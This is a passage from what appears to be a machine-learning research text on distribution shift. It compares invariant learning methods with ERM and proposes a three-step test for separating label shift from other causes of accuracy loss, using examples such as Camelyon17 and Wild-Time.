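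The evidence on missing inputs is more convincing. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was 69.9% accurate in new domains with only the inputs that clearly cause the label, and 77.0% accurate with all available inputs. In synthetic data with a known hidden confounder, adding inputs that reflect the confounder also reduced the error. These results agree with the experiment on English proficiency. An invariant method that discards an input because its relationship with the label varies may lose the information that would make the other inputs reliable.

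### A test that would isolate label shift

On natural data with labels in the test domain, researchers could measure the contribution of label shift directly:

1. Weight the test cases so that the classes have their training proportions, and recompute each model's accuracy. Any drop that remains comes from changes within the classes.
2. Return to the natural test proportions and correct the model's probabilities with the true label weights. The gain in accuracy is the cost of the outdated threshold.
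3. Resample the training domains to have equal class proportions, and retrain both ERM and the invariant methods. For comparison, retrain them on random samples of the same size with the original proportions. If equal proportions help the invariant methods more than ERM, label shift among the training domains had damaged their features.

All three steps are needed because label shift can do harm even when accuracy doesn't change. The rule that follows the radiologist's sign is as accurate with 10% positives as with 50%, so the first step shows no gap, but the second shows that a corrected threshold would halve the error.

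The first step requires only a model's accuracy on each class, so it can sometimes be applied to published results. For the sepsis model that Guo and colleagues trained on records from 2008 to 2010, this step closes none of the gap. Weighting the later patients to match the earlier prevalence of sepsis gives an accuracy of about 63.1%, slightly below the unweighted 63.3%. The decline that Holzinger and Colletti found on future Amazon reviews cannot come from a change in the mix of star ratings alone, because their score weights every rating equally. Both results are for models without an invariance penalty.

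Tachet des Combes and colleagues came close to carrying out the second and third steps in domain adaptation. On four image benchmarks, before altering them, they found that a version of DANN with the true label weights was 2.1 to 5.1 points more accurate than ordinary DANN. This difference estimates how much accuracy an invariant method loses under moderate label shift, although their version also balanced the classes in the label loss, which may account for some of the gain. RLSbench measured the benefit of correcting for label shift on a much larger scale, but with artificially imposed shifts.

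Camelyon17 has the same proportion of tumour tissue for every hospital by design. A second version that kept each hospital's natural proportion would show how much label shift worsens the methods' performance.

The comparisons of invariant methods on time-stamped records did not include these steps. *Wild-Time* would be a good place to try them first, because CORAL and IRM fell clearly behind ERM on two of its tasks and the later examples already have labels.
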